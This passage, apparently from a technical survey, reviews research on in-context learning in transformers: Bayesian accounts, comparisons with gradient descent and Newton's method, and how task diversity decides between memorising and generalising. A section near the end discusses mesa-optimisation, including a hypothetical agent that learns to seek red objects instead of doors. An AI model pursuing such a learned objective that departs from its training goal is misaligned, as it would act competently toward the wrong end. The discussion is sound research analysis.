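*An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2021) models ordinary text as a collection of documents that each have a hidden concept. Biographies on Wikipedia, for instance, tend to give a name, then a nationality, then an occupation. To predict such a document well, a model must infer its concept from the earlier sentences. The same inference helps with the prompt "Albert Einstein was German, Mahatma Gandhi was Indian, Marie Curie was", which GPT-3 completes with "Polish".

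In the formal model, each concept $\theta$ sets the transition probabilities of a hidden Markov model, a simple text generator that moves at random between unseen states and emits a token at each. Prompts differ from the documents this generator produces. In a biography, "German" is followed by an occupation such as "physicist", but in the prompt it is followed by "Mahatma Gandhi". Such jumps between examples are improbable under the training distribution and could by chance favour a wrong concept.

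Xie and colleagues' main theorem gives a condition under which the posterior converges on the true concept despite misleading evidence from the boundaries between examples. The evidence within each example, measured by the divergence between the true concept's predictions and those of any other concept, must exceed a bound on the misleading evidence. Suppose each example favours the true concept by a factor of 9, and each boundary favours a wrong one by a factor of at most 3. The net factor is then at least 3 per example, so the posterior converges. As the number of examples goes to infinity, the model's error falls to the lowest that any predictor could achieve. Longer examples help because they add evidence without adding boundaries. If two concepts are too similar to meet the condition, confusing them does less harm because they make similar predictions.

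The theorem assumes that the model has learned the training distribution perfectly and that the prompt's concept is among the training concepts, which excludes the word-counting rule. It also assumes that the separator between examples is not strong evidence for a wrong concept, and that every prompt has nonzero probability under the true concept.

To test the theory, Xie and colleagues built a synthetic dataset called GINC from five concepts, with 1,000 documents and about 10 million tokens. They trained transformers on it, and also LSTMs, an older kind of network that reads one token at a time and has no attention. Both learned in context, and both did better with more examples and with longer ones. When the training data contained a single concept, extra examples didn't help. In-context learning also failed when the training text consisted of random transitions, so seeing every pair of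 tokens was not enough. As the theory predicts, it also failed when the prompts came from five concepts absent from training. But five concepts make a very narrow prior, so we can infer little from this failure about networks trained on thousands of tasks.

The theory does not cover some of the results. With 64 examples of ten tokens each, a 12-layer transformer reached 81% accuracy on one version of GINC and a 16-layer one reached 85%, although both had the same loss on held-out text like the training data. One possible reason is that prompts are so unlike the training documents that this loss hardly measures how a model handles them. An LSTM with fewer parameters than any of the transformers reached 96%, perhaps because its structure resembles a hidden Markov model. Reordering the same four examples changed a 4-layer transformer's accuracy by 10 to 40%.

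### Networks trained as Bayesian predictors

Müller and colleagues trained a transformer specifically to approximate Bayesian inference, whereas in GINC Bayesian behaviour was a by-product of predicting text. They generated artificial datasets from a chosen prior, hid some of the answers, and trained the transformer to predict them from the rest of the data. They called the trained model a prior-data fitted network. The method only requires that one can generate data from the prior, while standard methods of approximate Bayesian inference need formulas for the probabilities involved.

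They first tried a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over smooth functions, as the prior because its exact answer is known. The network's predicted means and confidence intervals were almost indistinguishable from the exact ones, and the loss stayed close to the optimum for datasets of up to 2,000 examples. They then made the smoothness and scale of the functions unknown, which rules out an exact formula. The network came closer to the right answer than two standard approximations and was over 200 times faster than the faster one, because it needs only a forward pass.

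TabPFN, a network of this type for tables of data, takes the rows of a real table as in-context examples and predicts the missing entries, although it was trained only on synthetic tables. According to *TabClustPFN* (2026), TabPFN's designed prior generates datasets from random networks of cause and effect, and training used about 130 million of them. *Seldon TFM family* (2026), which presents newer networks of this kind, says that such a network works well on a real table only to the extent that the table resembles those drawn from the prior.

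### Averaging over tasks instead of choosing one

Bai and colleagues explained success on mixed tasks as algorithm selection, in which the network tests several methods on the prompt and uses the ones that do best. Panwar, Ahuja and Goyal (*In-Context Learning through the Bayesian Prism*, 2023) argued that this needs no separate selection step, because the Bayesian average already shifts its weight to the right task as examples accumulate.

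Panwar and colleagues trained a 12-layer transformer on two families of linear rules with ten coefficients. The first coefficient was 3 in one family and −3 in the other, and the remaining nine were random. Before any examples, the Bayesian estimate of the first coefficient is 0, a value that occurs in neither family. It is still the best guess, because guessing 0 gives a squared error of 9 every time, while guessing 3 gives 0 half the time and 36 the other half, an average of 18. A network that first picked a family and then solved the problem would guess 3 or −3 instead. They recovered the coefficients implied by the transformer's answers, and these were nearly identical to the Bayesian estimate at every prompt length, including the short prompts where the two explanations differ most.

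Panwar and colleagues also tested whether transformers have a built-in bias toward simple rules. In one experiment, the tasks were sums of waves of different frequencies. When every frequency was equally common in training, the network showed no bias toward any of them. When low frequencies were more common, it predicted low frequencies from short prompts, and when high frequencies were more common, it favored the more complicated functions. In these experiments, the bias came from the training data, not the architecture.

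In *Dual Operating Modes of In-Context Learning* (2024), a 10-layer transformer also approximated the Bayesian predictor, but less closely as the number of input dimensions and task groups in the prior increased.

### Identifying a task and learning it

Xie and colleagues' theorem concerns infinitely many examples, but real prompts contain few. In *The Learnability of In-Context Learning*, Wies, Levine and Shashua (2023) proved a guarantee for a finite number of examples. Their proof allows almost any mixture of tasks and does not require perfect pretraining. As the number of examples grows, the probability of the prompt under a wrong task shrinks exponentially relative to its probability under the right one, so a moderate number of examples is enough to identify the task.

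Wies and colleagues concluded that in their setting in-context learning is more about identifying a task than learning it, since the model has already learned every task in pretraining. Their guarantee holds even when the labels in the prompt are random, because the inputs alone can identify the task. For example, a list of film reviews suggests sentiment labelling, whatever labels follow them. The guarantee requires that different tasks produce very different text. Normal and flipped labelling don't meet this condition because they share the same inputs and differ only in a single label, so the labels are the only evidence of which task applies. Wies and colleagues also assume a minimum prior for every task and leave tasks outside pretraining as an open question.

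Identification and learning are easier to separate in the analysis by Wakayama and Suzuki (2025), in *In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference*. Each of their prompts comes from one of several families, such as linear rules or curved ones, and then from a particular function within that family. They split the error of any in-context learner into two parts:

$$\text{error} = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[(M - M_{\text{Bayes}})^2\big]}_{\text{Bayes gap}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[\operatorname{Var}(f(x) \mid D)\big]}_{\text{posterior variance}}$$

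The Bayes gap is the distance between the network's prediction $M$ and the Bayesian one, and more pretraining can reduce it. The posterior variance is the uncertainty about the function $f$ that remains after seeing the examples, and only more examples can reduce it. Wakayama and Suzuki proved that uncertainty about which family $f$ belongs to disappears exponentially fast. Estimating the function within the right family usually takes many more examples. In their experiments, a GPT-2-type transformer needed only a few examples to come close to a predictor that was given the family.

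Liu, Tang and Huang (2026), in *A Theoretical Interpretation of In-Context Learning via Probabilistic Modeling*, calculated how slow the second stage is in a related model, where the network picks the parameter values that make the examples most probable instead of averaging over tasks. With $K$ unknown parameters and $n$ well-chosen examples, the excess error is about $K/2n$, so halving it takes twice as many examples. Wakayama and Suzuki therefore suggest that tests with a few examples mainly measure whether a model can tell tasks apart, and that measuring learning within a family requires longer prompts.

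If test inputs are distributed differently from training inputs, the network's predictions may no longer be close to the Bayesian prediction, even for a task well within its prior. For example, the single attention layer overshoots on inputs twice the usual size.

In *Optimal In-context Adaptivity and Distributional Robustness of Transformers*, Ma, Wang and Samworth (2025) studied what happens when the mix of tasks changes between training and use. They proved that a large enough transformer with enough pretraining learns easy tasks faster than hard ones, at the best possible rate for each, without being told the difficulty. One term in their error bound is the error from imperfect training multiplied by a factor that measures the change in the mix. If every test prompt comes from a single task with prior $p$, this factor is $\sqrt{1/p}$. It is about 3 for the flipped task and 1,000 for a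 task with a prior of one in a million. For a task with prior zero, the factor is infinite, so the bound gives no guarantee.

### How the Bayesian account fits with gradient descent

The Bayesian formula specifies which prediction is best, and gradient descent is one way to compute a prediction, so a network can fit both descriptions. *Can pretrained Transformers deliver semiparametrically efficient inference?* (2026) uses the Bayesian view to describe the target of pretraining and the algorithmic view to describe how a transformer can reach it.

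Linear regression is the clearest case. Suppose the coefficients $w$ of each training task come from a normal distribution with mean zero and variance $\tau^2$, and the answers contain normal noise with variance $\sigma^2$. Apart from a constant, the logarithm of the posterior is

$$-\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\sum_i (y_i - w \cdot x_i)^2 - \frac{1}{2\tau^2}\|w\|^2$$

Maximising this is the same as minimising the squared error plus a penalty $\lambda\|w\|^2$ with $\lambda = \sigma^2/\tau^2$, which is ridge regression. The posterior is a normal distribution, so its mean is at its peak, and the Bayesian prediction is exactly the ridge prediction, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) also notes. When the two variances are equal, $\lambda = 1$, which lowered the slope from 2 to 1.67 in the earlier example because the prior gives more weight to slopes near zero. With less noise, $\lambda$ shrinks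 and the prediction approaches the least-squares prediction.

A transformer that reaches the ridge solution by gradient descent, like the one Bai and colleagues constructed, is thus performing Bayesian inference. Kang, Lee and Cheng (2026), in *Transformers Can Learn Posterior Predictive Distributions In-Context*, extended this to Gaussian processes. In their construction, each attention layer takes one step of an iterative method that converges to both the Bayesian prediction and its uncertainty, and the error falls exponentially with the number of layers. They also found that the fixed step size can become too large when a prompt has more examples than the training prompts did. Dividing the attention coefficients by their sum, as softmax does, largely prevents this.

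The Bayesian view also suggests why transformers would perform gradient descent. Panwar and colleagues proposed that they seem to do so because it is the best approximation to Bayesian inference within their capacity. Mahankali and colleagues' single attention layer is consistent with this, since one gradient step was the closest it could get to the ridge solution. For deep networks, the proposal is still a hypothesis.

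In other cases the two accounts make different predictions. Zhang (2026), in *Bayesian Optimality of In-Context Learning with Selective State Spaces*, constructed tasks in which the noise in one answer is related to the noise in the next. If the last answer was too high, the next will probably also be too high. A Bayesian predictor uses this pattern, but a method that only finds the rule with the smallest average error on the examples ignores it. Zhang proved that every such method does worse than the Bayesian predictor, however well it minimises that error. Where the accounts agree, correct answers don't show which algorithm the model uses, because gradient descent and an exact matrix formula can produce the same ridge prediction.

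### A learner as general as its prior

If a network makes the Bayesian prediction, its prior limits what it can learn from a prompt, but it can still learn tasks it never saw in training. When the prior covers all linear rules, for example, almost every new prompt has coefficients that never occurred in training. The posterior still converges on them because the prior gives some probability to every region around them. If this counts as "identifying a known task", so does most of statistics. The difference between task recognition and task learning therefore depends largely on how broad the prior is.

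Solomonoff induction, a theoretical method from the 1960s, has the broadest prior in the literature. It considers every possible computer program as an explanation of the data. A program of $L$ bits gets a weight of about $2^{-L}$, so shorter programs count for more, but every computable rule gets some weight. Such a broad prior requires surprisingly few extra examples. If each example is nine times likelier under the right rule than under a rival, it provides about 3.2 bits of evidence, so the right rule overtakes the rival after about 32 examples even if it takes 100 more bits to write.

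No computer can carry out Solomonoff induction exactly, because that would require knowing the output of every program, including those that never stop. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) cites an argument by the philosopher Tom Sterkenburg that no computable approximation can keep any of its optimality properties. Researchers have still trained networks to approximate it. *Learning Universal Predictors* (2024) trained networks on the outputs of random programs, and the results suggested that networks can learn universal prediction strategies from such data. In *Universal pre-training by iterated random computation*, Bloem (2025) trained models on random data that had been passed through random computations, and found that they learned in context on a variety of real datasets and did so better at larger scale.

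A fixed network can only approximate such a prior, because it has a limited number of layers and a limited context. For pretrained language models, the prior is implicit in the training text. Nobody chose it or can write it down, so the theory alone cannot establish how general these models are. The prior also does not strictly limit real networks, which can depart from the ideal predictor. Panwar and colleagues found that transformers trained on enough different families of functions also succeeded on families that were missing from the training mixture.

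## Which algorithm small transformers learn when trained on regression

To find out which algorithm training produces, researchers train small transformers from scratch on regression problems and compare them with textbook methods. These experiments are needed because proofs establish only which algorithms a transformer can carry out, and the Bayesian theory describes only which predictions minimize the training loss.

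### Four kinds of function

Garg, Tsipras and colleagues (2022), in *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?*, trained 12-layer transformers with 9.5 million weights on prompts that each used a new random function. The simplest functions were linear, with 20 random coefficients and no noise. Least squares reaches zero error on these after 20 examples, which are just enough to determine the 20 coefficients. On a scale where always guessing zero gives an error of 1, the transformer's error was 0.02 after 20 examples and 0.0006 after 40.

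Memorisation cannot explain this, because even using the best of the 32 million coefficient vectors seen in training for each test prompt would give an error of about 0.2. Two simple methods also did far worse than the transformer. One averages the answers of the nearest examples, and the other estimates the coefficients by averaging $y_i x_i$. The second is the same as one gradient step from zero, apart from the step size, so the deep network was doing much more than a single linear-attention layer can.

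Garg and colleagues then added noise to the answers at test time. The error of least squares is known to peak when there are about as many examples as coefficients, because it then fits the noise exactly. The transformer, which had been trained only on noiseless data, showed the same kind of peak. This is better evidence that the two share a method than similar accuracy would be, since any good method is accurate.

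They trained separate transformers on three other kinds of function:

| Functions | Examples | Transformer's error | Error of textbook methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 40 | 0.0006 | 0 (least squares) |
| Linear, with only 3 of 20 coefficients nonzero | 10 | 0.09 | 0.08 (Lasso) |
| Decision trees with four levels of yes/no splits | 100 | 0.12 | 0.62 (XGBoost), 0.80 (greedy tree learning) |
| Neural networks with 100 hidden units | 100 | 0.17 | 0.17 (a network of the same shape, trained on the examples) |

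Lasso is least squares with a penalty that pushes most coefficients to zero, and XGBoost combines many small decision trees. The transformer's large advantage on decision trees is less impressive than it looks, because it had trained on random trees of exactly this kind, which all split at zero. XGBoost's error fell to 0.31 when it received only the signs of the inputs.

Each of the table's four rows is a different network specialized for one class of functions, though their abilities overlapped somewhat. The transformer trained on functions computed by neural networks could also learn linear functions, but it needed 100 examples to reach an error of 0.01, whereas least squares needs 20 to reach 0.

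The transformer trained on linear functions was also sensitive to the scale of its inputs. With 40 examples, tripling the inputs raised its error to 0.58, while tripling the true coefficients raised it only to 0.028. The single trained attention layer that Zhang, Frei and Bartlett analysed has the same weakness.

### Comparing predictions and reading intermediate layers

With enough noiseless examples, every sensible method finds the true rule, so accuracy alone hardly separates them. Akyürek and colleagues therefore used two measures to compare the transformer with each method. The squared prediction difference is the average squared gap between the transformer's and the method's predictions on the same queries. The implicit linear weight difference is the distance between the method's coefficients and those of a linear rule fitted to the transformer's predictions on many queries.

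The most informative prompts have fewer examples than coefficients. Suppose the only example has the input (1, 1) and the answer 2. The coefficients (2, 0), (0, 2) and (1, 1) all fit it perfectly, and least squares by convention picks the shortest vector, (1, 1). On problems with eight coefficients, the predictions of a 16-layer transformer consistently matched those of least squares, with a squared difference below 0.01 for almost any number of examples. Nearest neighbours matched the transformer considerably less well. When the training data contained noise, the transformer's predictions were closest to those of ridge regression with the penalty $\sigma^2/\tau^2$ that Bayesian theory prescribes, at every noise level tested.

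The best match also depended on depth. On noiseless data, a one-layer transformer was closest to a single gradient step, though the fit was poor. Transformers with two to four layers were closest to ridge regression, and those with eight or more were closest to least squares. Ridge regression isn't optimal without noise, so limited depth presumably kept the shallower networks from matching least squares. Networks of different sizes can thus learn different algorithms from the same training data.

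Akyürek and colleagues froze the network and trained small probe networks to recover quantities from its intermediate vectors. The probes could recover the sum $\sum y_i x_i$ around layer 7 and the least-squares coefficients around layer 12. This order is expected because the formula for the coefficients uses the sum. The probes did significantly worse on a control transformer trained on one fixed rule, which could do its task without learning from the prompt.

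However, I would expect almost any regression method to produce these readings, since gradient descent and ridge regression both use that sum. The best probes were also nonlinear, so they may have done part of the computation themselves.

### Comparing the weights themselves

The claim that training produces gradient descent is secure for one very small network, a single layer of linear attention. Von Oswald and colleagues compared the trained weights of this layer directly with their hand-made construction, after correcting for differences that don't affect the output, such as scaling one matrix up and another down by the same factor. The weights matched, and averaging the two sets gave a layer with the same loss. The trained layer also failed in the same way as gradient descent on inputs larger than those in training.

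Trained networks with two or five layers did better than two or five steps of plain gradient descent. Their behaviour matched a variant that von Oswald and colleagues named GD++, which also transforms the inputs at each step:

$$x_j \leftarrow (I - \gamma XX^\top)\,x_j$$

The columns of $X$ are the inputs, and the transformation shrinks them most in the directions where they vary most. Suppose the squared inputs sum to 4 in one direction and 1 in another, and $\gamma = 0.1$. The transformation multiplies the inputs by 0.6 and 0.9, so the sums become 1.44 and 0.81, and their ratio falls from 4 to about 1.8. Plain gradient descent is slow when this ratio is large, because a step size small enough for the first direction is too small for the second. Reducing the ratio therefore speeds up later steps.

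With a separate step size and $\gamma$ for each layer, GD++ matched the five-layer network almost perfectly. But averaging the weights now increased the loss, so the evidence for deep networks is mostly behavioural. The agreement was looser with softmax attention.

### Gradient descent or Newton's method?

Fu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression*, argued that deep transformers do not run gradient descent at all. Gradient descent is a first-order method, which uses only the slope of the loss. Second-order methods also use its curvature, meaning how quickly the slope changes. Fu and colleagues' main example is iterative Newton, which improves an estimate $M_k$ of the inverse of $S = X^\top X$ (with the inputs now as rows of $X$):

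$$M_{k+1} = 2M_k - M_k S M_k, \qquad w_k = M_k X^\top y$$

For the examples (1, 2) and (2, 4), $S = 5$ and $X^\top y = 10$. If $M_0 = 0.1$, the first estimate of the slope is 1, which is also where gradient descent arrives after one step of size 0.2. From there the two methods separate:

| Further updates | Gradient descent | Iterative Newton |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 1.75 | 1.875 |
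| 3 | 1.875 | 1.992 |
| 4 | 1.9375 | 1.99997 |

When gradient descent halves the remaining error with each update, four updates of Newton's method achieve as much as 16 gradient steps from zero, because each Newton update squares the relative error. In general, gradient descent needs about $\kappa\log(1/\varepsilon)$ steps to reach an error of $\varepsilon$, and Newton's method needs about $\log\kappa + \log\log(1/\varepsilon)$, where $\kappa$ again measures how uneven the inputs are.

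Newton's method converges faster than gradient descent, so the rate at which a transformer's predictions improve from layer to layer can help show which one it resembles. Fu and colleagues froze a trained 12-layer transformer and fitted a new output layer at each depth to get a prediction from every layer. They then found how many Newton updates, and how many gradient steps, produced the errors most similar to each layer's. Between layers 3 and 9, each layer corresponded to about three more Newton updates. The matching number of gradient steps grew exponentially, and some single layers made as much progress as hundreds of steps.

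They also tested inputs with $\kappa = 100$, choosing the uneven directions at random for each prompt so that no fixed correction in the weights could help. Gradient descent needed 2,000 steps on these inputs. The transformer still performed about as well as 21 Newton updates, the same number as with evenly spread inputs.

This is strong evidence against plain gradient descent at one step per layer. It is weaker evidence for Newton's method in particular, because the layers' progress matched another method that uses curvature equally well. Fu and colleagues do not claim that the transformers use Newton's method specifically. Their proof gives a transformer that makes one Newton update per layer, but the trained layers progressed about three times as fast, so training did not produce that construction.

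Vladymyrov, Sandler and colleagues (2024) resolved much of the dispute in *Linear Transformers are Versatile In-Context Learners* by proving that GD++ itself converges at a second-order rate. Although it is named after gradient descent, GD++ uses curvature by repeatedly transforming the inputs. Both sides had therefore found that deep networks converge faster than plain gradient descent, and the remaining disagreement is partly about what to call the algorithm.

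Vladymyrov and colleagues also trained linear-attention networks on prompts with different noise levels, and these networks learned another algorithm, which outperformed GD++. It shrinks the answers by a factor that depends on their overall size, which helps to adjust for noise, and it carries over part of each update to the next. This single method adapts to unknown noise, whereas Bai and colleagues had handled it by running several methods and choosing among them.

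### Why matching outputs do not identify an algorithm

Several methods reach the least-squares solution, so a transformer's predictions matching that solution doesn't show which method it uses. Measuring the error after each layer narrows the choice to methods that converge about as fast as the transformer, but there can be several of these. An output layer fitted to an intermediate layer shows what information that layer contains, but later layers may not use that information.

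A transformer can also match a classical algorithm on typical prompts but differ from it on others. Zhang and Cao cite work from 2024 on adversarial attacks, which are changes to a prompt chosen to cause large errors. Attacks on one transformer transferred poorly to classical algorithms, and even to transformers trained from a different random start. If all these networks computed exactly the least-squares solution, an attack on one should work on the others.

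Identifying the algorithm is hard even in very simple networks. According to *In-context learning of solution to simple linear regression task* (2026), linear attention can also approximate a direct formula for the solution, without taking gradient steps. Networks trained to output the least-squares estimate mainly used it when training penalised large weights, but the formula did not fully explain what they computed.

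### In-context learning without attention

Attention is not necessary for this kind of learning. In *MLPs Learn In-Context on Regression and Classification Tasks*, Tong and Pehlevan (2024) trained plain feed-forward networks, which receive the whole prompt as one list of numbers. They also trained Mixers, which alternate feed-forward layers that work within each position with ones that work across positions. On linear regression with eight coefficients, both came close to the optimal ridge solution with about as much computation as a transformer needed.

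In regression, the plain networks failed completely on prompts with more than 26 examples. Mixers stayed near the optimum even on very long prompts, while transformers became somewhat less reliable on them. In classification, even the plain networks handled longer prompts.

Explanations of in-context learning that depend on attention are therefore incomplete, at least for small regression problems. The training objective seems to matter more, because it rewards the Bayesian prediction in any architecture, and several architectures can get close to it. Tong and Pehlevan leave open whether feed-forward networks could compete on natural language at scale.

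Architecture still affects which method a network learns. Fu and colleagues found that an LSTM trained on the same regression task made much larger errors than a transformer and fitted recent examples better than early ones. They suggest that the LSTM's limited memory forces it to learn from examples as they arrive, whereas a transformer can use attention to look back at all of them.

### Efficiency in long prompts

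*Technical Debt in In-Context Learning* (Joo and Klabjan, 2025) measured how many more examples a transformer needs than the best possible learner to reach the same accuracy. The functions to be learned were sums of waves with one to ten frequencies, so the learner had to infer both the number of frequencies and their coefficients. The best possible learner was the Bayesian average over all ten possible numbers of frequencies.

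For easy targets, which took 19 examples on average, the transformer needed at most 10% more examples than the optimum. The excess rose to about 20% for harder targets and 45% for the hardest. On short prompts, the transformer beat standard statistical methods that pick one number of frequencies and then fit the coefficients. On demanding targets, however, it failed in about a fifth of cases even with three times as many examples as the best method needed.

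This happens because the gap between the transformer's predictions and the Bayesian ones stops shrinking after a few examples. For example, suppose the best possible error with $n$ examples is $1/n$, and the transformer's error is always 0.01 higher. To reach an error of 0.05, the best learner needs 20 examples and the transformer needs 25. To reach 0.02, they need 50 and 100, and the transformer never reaches 0.01.

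Larger models and longer training prompts narrowed the gap but did not close it. Joo and Klabjan conclude that the inefficiency is intrinsic to in-context learning. That conclusion is stronger than their proof supports, because the proof assumes that the gap never vanishes. Still, these transformers meet only part of the standard for a good learning algorithm. Their error keeps falling with more examples, as Kirsch and colleagues' definition requires, but they use the examples less and less efficiently.

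### Next-token training and mesa-optimisation

All these networks were trained on sets of examples. In *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers*, von Oswald, Schlegel and colleagues (2023) instead trained transformers to predict the next element of a sequence, as language models do. In the basic version, each sequence followed its own linear rule, as in the proof by Zheng and colleagues, but with some noise.

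The first attention layer learned to combine each element with the one before it, which turns the sequence into a set of input-output pairs. Later layers behaved like an algorithm that fits a linear rule to these pairs. Probes read the next element more accurately from deeper layers and also recovered inputs that the network had corrected for curvature. As the context grew longer, the errors of standard transformers with three and seven layers fell almost exactly like those of three and seven steps of the proposed algorithm. The match is more convincing because von Oswald and colleagues had tuned the algorithm for accuracy, without fitting it to the transformers.

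Without further training, the same networks could also learn linear regression from examples, although less well than a dedicated method. The first layer still paired every element with the next, so it paired $y_1$ with the unrelated $x_2$ as well as $x_1$ with $y_1$. Training a separator token to go between the examples improved the results considerably.

Von Oswald and colleagues describe this as mesa-optimisation, a term from *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019). Hubinger and colleagues define an optimiser as a system that searches through possibilities for ones that score well on an objective represented inside it. Training is the base optimiser. If it produces a network that is itself an optimiser, that network is a mesa-optimiser, and its objective is the mesa-objective.

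Whether something is an optimiser depends on its internal structure. A bottle cap keeps water in the bottle, but it does not search for ways to do so. Accurate regression therefore does not prove mesa-optimisation, which is why the dispute over algorithms matters. A network that improves a set of coefficients layer by layer fits the definition reasonably well, but one that evaluates a direct formula reaches the same answer without any search.

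Hubinger and colleagues were mainly worried about mesa-objectives that differ from the training objective. In one of their examples, an agent is trained to reach doors in mazes where every door is red. It might instead learn to seek red objects, and in a maze with blue doors it would competently navigate to the wrong place. The unwanted pairs in the regression test are a mild analogue, because fitting neighbouring elements was right for the training sequences but partly wrong for the new task.

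Unlike the agent in the maze, which chooses actions to bring about a state of its environment, the regression networks adjust a few implicit coefficients to reduce the squared error on the numbers in the prompt, and those coefficients disappear with the context. The networks do not compare plans or predict the effects of their outputs, and their loss does not depend on anything outside the prompt. The experiments support mesa-optimisation in the narrow sense of an inner procedure that minimises a small regression loss, which von Oswald and colleagues call a "concrete toy model". They provide no evidence of a system that pursues goals, and could not have done so, because these networks had no actions to choose.

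## How the variety of training tasks decides between memorising and generalising

Garg and colleagues trained their networks on 32 million different rules, so learning regression in general was the only practical way for the networks to do well. When the training data contains far fewer tasks, a network can store them and use the examples in a prompt only to identify which one applies. Task diversity, the number and spread of distinct tasks in the training data, helps determine whether a network memorises tasks or learns a general method, and so whether it can handle a new task.

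### Two solutions for a finite pool of tasks

In *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) trained transformers on linear regression with a fixed pool of tasks. Before training, they drew $M$ coefficient vectors $w^{(1)}, \dots, w^{(M)}$ from a standard normal distribution. Every training prompt used one of these vectors, with fresh inputs and fresh noise of variance $\sigma^2$.

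They compared the networks with two ideal predictors. The memorising solution assumes that every prompt comes from the pool. It averages the stored vectors, and gives more weight to those that fit the examples better:

$$w_{\text{mem}} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} p_m\, w^{(m)}, \qquad p_m = \frac{\exp\left(-\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\sum_i (y_i - w^{(m)} \cdot x_i)^2\right)}{\sum_{l=1}^{M}\exp\left(-\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\sum_i (y_i - w^{(l)} \cdot x_i)^2\right)}$$

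This is the Bayesian prediction for a prior that gives each task in the pool probability $1/M$ and every other task zero. The generalising solution estimates the coefficients from the context alone, using ridge regression with a penalty of $\sigma^2$, $w_{\text{gen}} = (X^\top X + \sigma^2 I)^{-1}X^\top y$. This is the Bayesian prediction when the coefficients can be any draw from the normal distribution.

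Suppose the pool contains only the slopes +1 and −1, every input is 1, and the noise variance is 0.25. A new task has a slope of 0.5, and its answers happen to have no noise, so every answer is 0.5. After one example, the slope +1 misses the answer by 0.5 and the slope −1 misses it by 1.5. The memorising solution weights them in proportion to $e^{-0.5}$ and $e^{-4.5}$, a ratio of about 55 to 1, and so estimates a slope of 0.96. Further examples push the estimate towards 1, the nearest slope in the pool, even though every answer is 0.5. Ridge regression gives 0.5/1.25 = 0.4 after one example and about 0.49 after ten.

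| Examples | New slope 0.5: memorising | New slope 0.5: ridge | Training slope 1: memorising | Training slope 1: ridge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.96 | 0.40 | 0.999 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 0.999 | 0.44 | 1.00 | 0.89 |
| 10 | 1.00 | 0.49 | 1.00 | 0.98 |

If the true slope is 1, which is in the pool, the memorising solution is almost exactly right after one example, while ridge regression's estimate is still 2% too low after ten. The training loss is computed only on tasks in the pool, so the memorising solution minimises it however large the pool is.

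### The diversity threshold in regression

Raventós and colleagues trained an eight-layer transformer on 128 million prompts, using regression problems with eight coefficients, up to 16 examples and a noise variance of 0.25. With pools of up to about 64 training tasks, the network's error closely tracked that of the memorising solution, and the network did badly on new tasks. With larger pools, its predictions moved towards those of ridge regression, and it did much better than the memorising solution on new tasks.

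They then doubled and quadrupled the number of training prompts without adding tasks to the pool. For pools of up to 16,384 tasks, the network usually memorised the tasks better, as one would expect when each task appears more often. For pools of 32,768 tasks or more, the extra prompts moved the network closer to ridge regression on both training tasks and new ones. The diversity threshold therefore lies between these two pool sizes. Training for twice as many steps gave the same threshold.

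Above the threshold, the network departs from the Bayesian optimum for its own training data. Even with 32,768 tasks, the memorising solution is noticeably worse than ridge regression on new tasks, so the pool is still not a good substitute for the normal distribution. A network that matches ridge regression therefore loses some accuracy on the training tasks. The argument that training leads to the Bayesian prediction fails here, because it implies the memorising solution for any finite pool. This favours general learning, since the network acquired an ability that its training objective did not strictly reward. However, the new tasks were still all linear rules with coefficients from the same distribution.

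The network may have handled new tasks by memorising the pool imprecisely, so that blurred copies of the stored tasks filled the gaps between them. To test this, Raventós and colleagues replaced each stored vector in the memorising solution with a cloud of vectors around it, and chose the cloud size that worked best on new tasks, but the transformer still did better than this blurred version. The threshold also rose only from roughly $2^{14}$ to $2^{16}$ tasks as the number of coefficients rose from 8 to 32, whereas covering the space of possible rules with stored examples would take a pool that grows exponentially with the number of coefficients.

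The threshold, the number of training tasks a network needs before it generalises, depends on the network's size and how it is trained. Weight decay, a training penalty on large weights, lowered the threshold, although predictions also got worse. In a smaller network, adding layers or using longer vectors raised it, so a network with more room to memorise needed more tasks. Kirsch and colleagues' image classifiers likewise generalised only when they had enough training tasks.

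### Generalisation that later disappears

The smaller network, with four layers, had its threshold between 2,048 and 4,096 tasks. With up to 1,024 tasks, its predictions first approached ridge regression and then turned back towards the memorising solution. The step at which they came closest to ridge regression grew roughly as $M^{0.47}$, where $M$ is the number of tasks, so four times as many tasks delayed the turn by a factor of about two. With more than 1,024 tasks, this pattern broke down, and the predictions were still approaching ridge regression after two million steps. Raventós and colleagues took this as evidence that too little training time does not fully explain the difference between the two sides of the threshold, though they acknowledged that no finite run can establish this conclusively.

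Researchers use the term transience for cases where a network learns to generalise and later loses the ability. *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* (Singh, Chan and colleagues, 2023) reports it in a classification task with images of handwritten characters. Each prompt contained eight labelled images followed by a query image, and three of the eight showed the same character as the query. Every character kept its label throughout training, so a network could recall the right label from its weights as well as copy it from the prompt.

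To measure copying, they randomly relabelled two characters as 0 or 1, so that the answer could be found only in the prompt. Accuracy on this test rose to a peak and then declined, while the training loss kept falling. An earlier experiment in the same setting had stopped after 500,000 steps, before the peak, whereas most of these runs lasted 50 million. The decline is surprising because copying already solved every training prompt.

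With 12,800 characters instead of 1,600, in-context learning peaked higher and declined more slowly, but deeper networks were not consistently better at retaining it. A moderately skewed distribution, with a few common characters and many rare ones, delayed the peak and slowed the decline. With extreme skew, in-context learning never appeared. A penalty on large weights seemed to prevent the decline, which is consistent with the effect of weight decay in regression.

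Memorising takes different forms in these two experiments. In the image task, a network that recalls a label from its weights can ignore the context. In regression, a network that has memorised the training tasks still needs the examples to identify the current task.

### A trade-off between loss and complexity

The diversity threshold and transience have a common explanation according to Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*. The memorising solution has the lower training loss, but it must contain a description of every task, so its complexity grows with the pool. The complexity of the generalising solution stays the same. They modelled a network's output as a weighted average of the two solutions' predictions, with weights that follow from the odds

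$$\log\frac{P(\text{mem})}{P(\text{gen})} = \gamma\, s^{1-\alpha}\,\Delta L \;-\; \log 2\,\big(K_{\text{mem}}^{\beta} - K_{\text{gen}}^{\beta}\big)$$

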